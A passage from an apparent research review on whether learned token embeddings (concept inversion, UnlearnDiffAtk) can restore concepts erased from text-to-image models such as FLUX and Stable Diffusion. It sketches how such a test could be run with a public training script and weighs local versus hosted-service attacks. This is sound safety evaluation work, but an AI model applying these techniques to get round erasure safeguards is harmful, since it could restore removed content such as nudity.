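UnlearnDiffAtk's results on FLUX make it plausible that learned embeddings would work, since a free vector avoids the search through T5's 32,100 tokens. But UnlearnDiffAtk fits several tokens to each prompt, while concept inversion needs one vector that works for all prompts. Hugging Face's *Advanced Flux Dreambooth LoRA Training with diffusers* (2024) announced a public training script that could be used to test this. The script learns new token embeddings for FLUX together with a LoRA adapter. *README flux*, a copy of the script's instructions, notes that the basic option learns embeddings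 only for the CLIP encoder, which in FLUX passes less information to the image model than T5 does. A test should leave out the adapter, learn a T5 embedding, and report success rates for both the erased and unerased models.

### Released models and hosted services

Researchers made all the erased models in these experiments themselves, from weights that developers had published intact. The studies identify no model that a developer released after removing a concept from its weights, though such models may exist. A model may be called safe for release because its training data was filtered, because its prompts or finished images are filtered, or because its weights were edited. The results on concept inversion bear directly only on the last case. Stable Diffusion 2.0, still the best-documented release with a concept deliberately reduced, relied on filtered data, so recovering nudity from it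 with a learned embedding would not be evidence about erasure after training.

The evidence on user-supplied embeddings is clearer for software that people run themselves. A 2024 code change to Hugging Face's library, *Add advanced training script + support textual inversion inference*, lets its FLUX pipeline load learned embeddings. Anyone running an erased FLUX model on their own computer could therefore use an embedding that someone else had trained.

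The attack can work on a hosted service only if the company runs an erased model and accepts embeddings from its customers. None of these studies documents such a service, so the upload attack on a commercial service remains a conjecture. Testing it would require the operator's cooperation, or at least knowledge of which model and erasure method the service uses.
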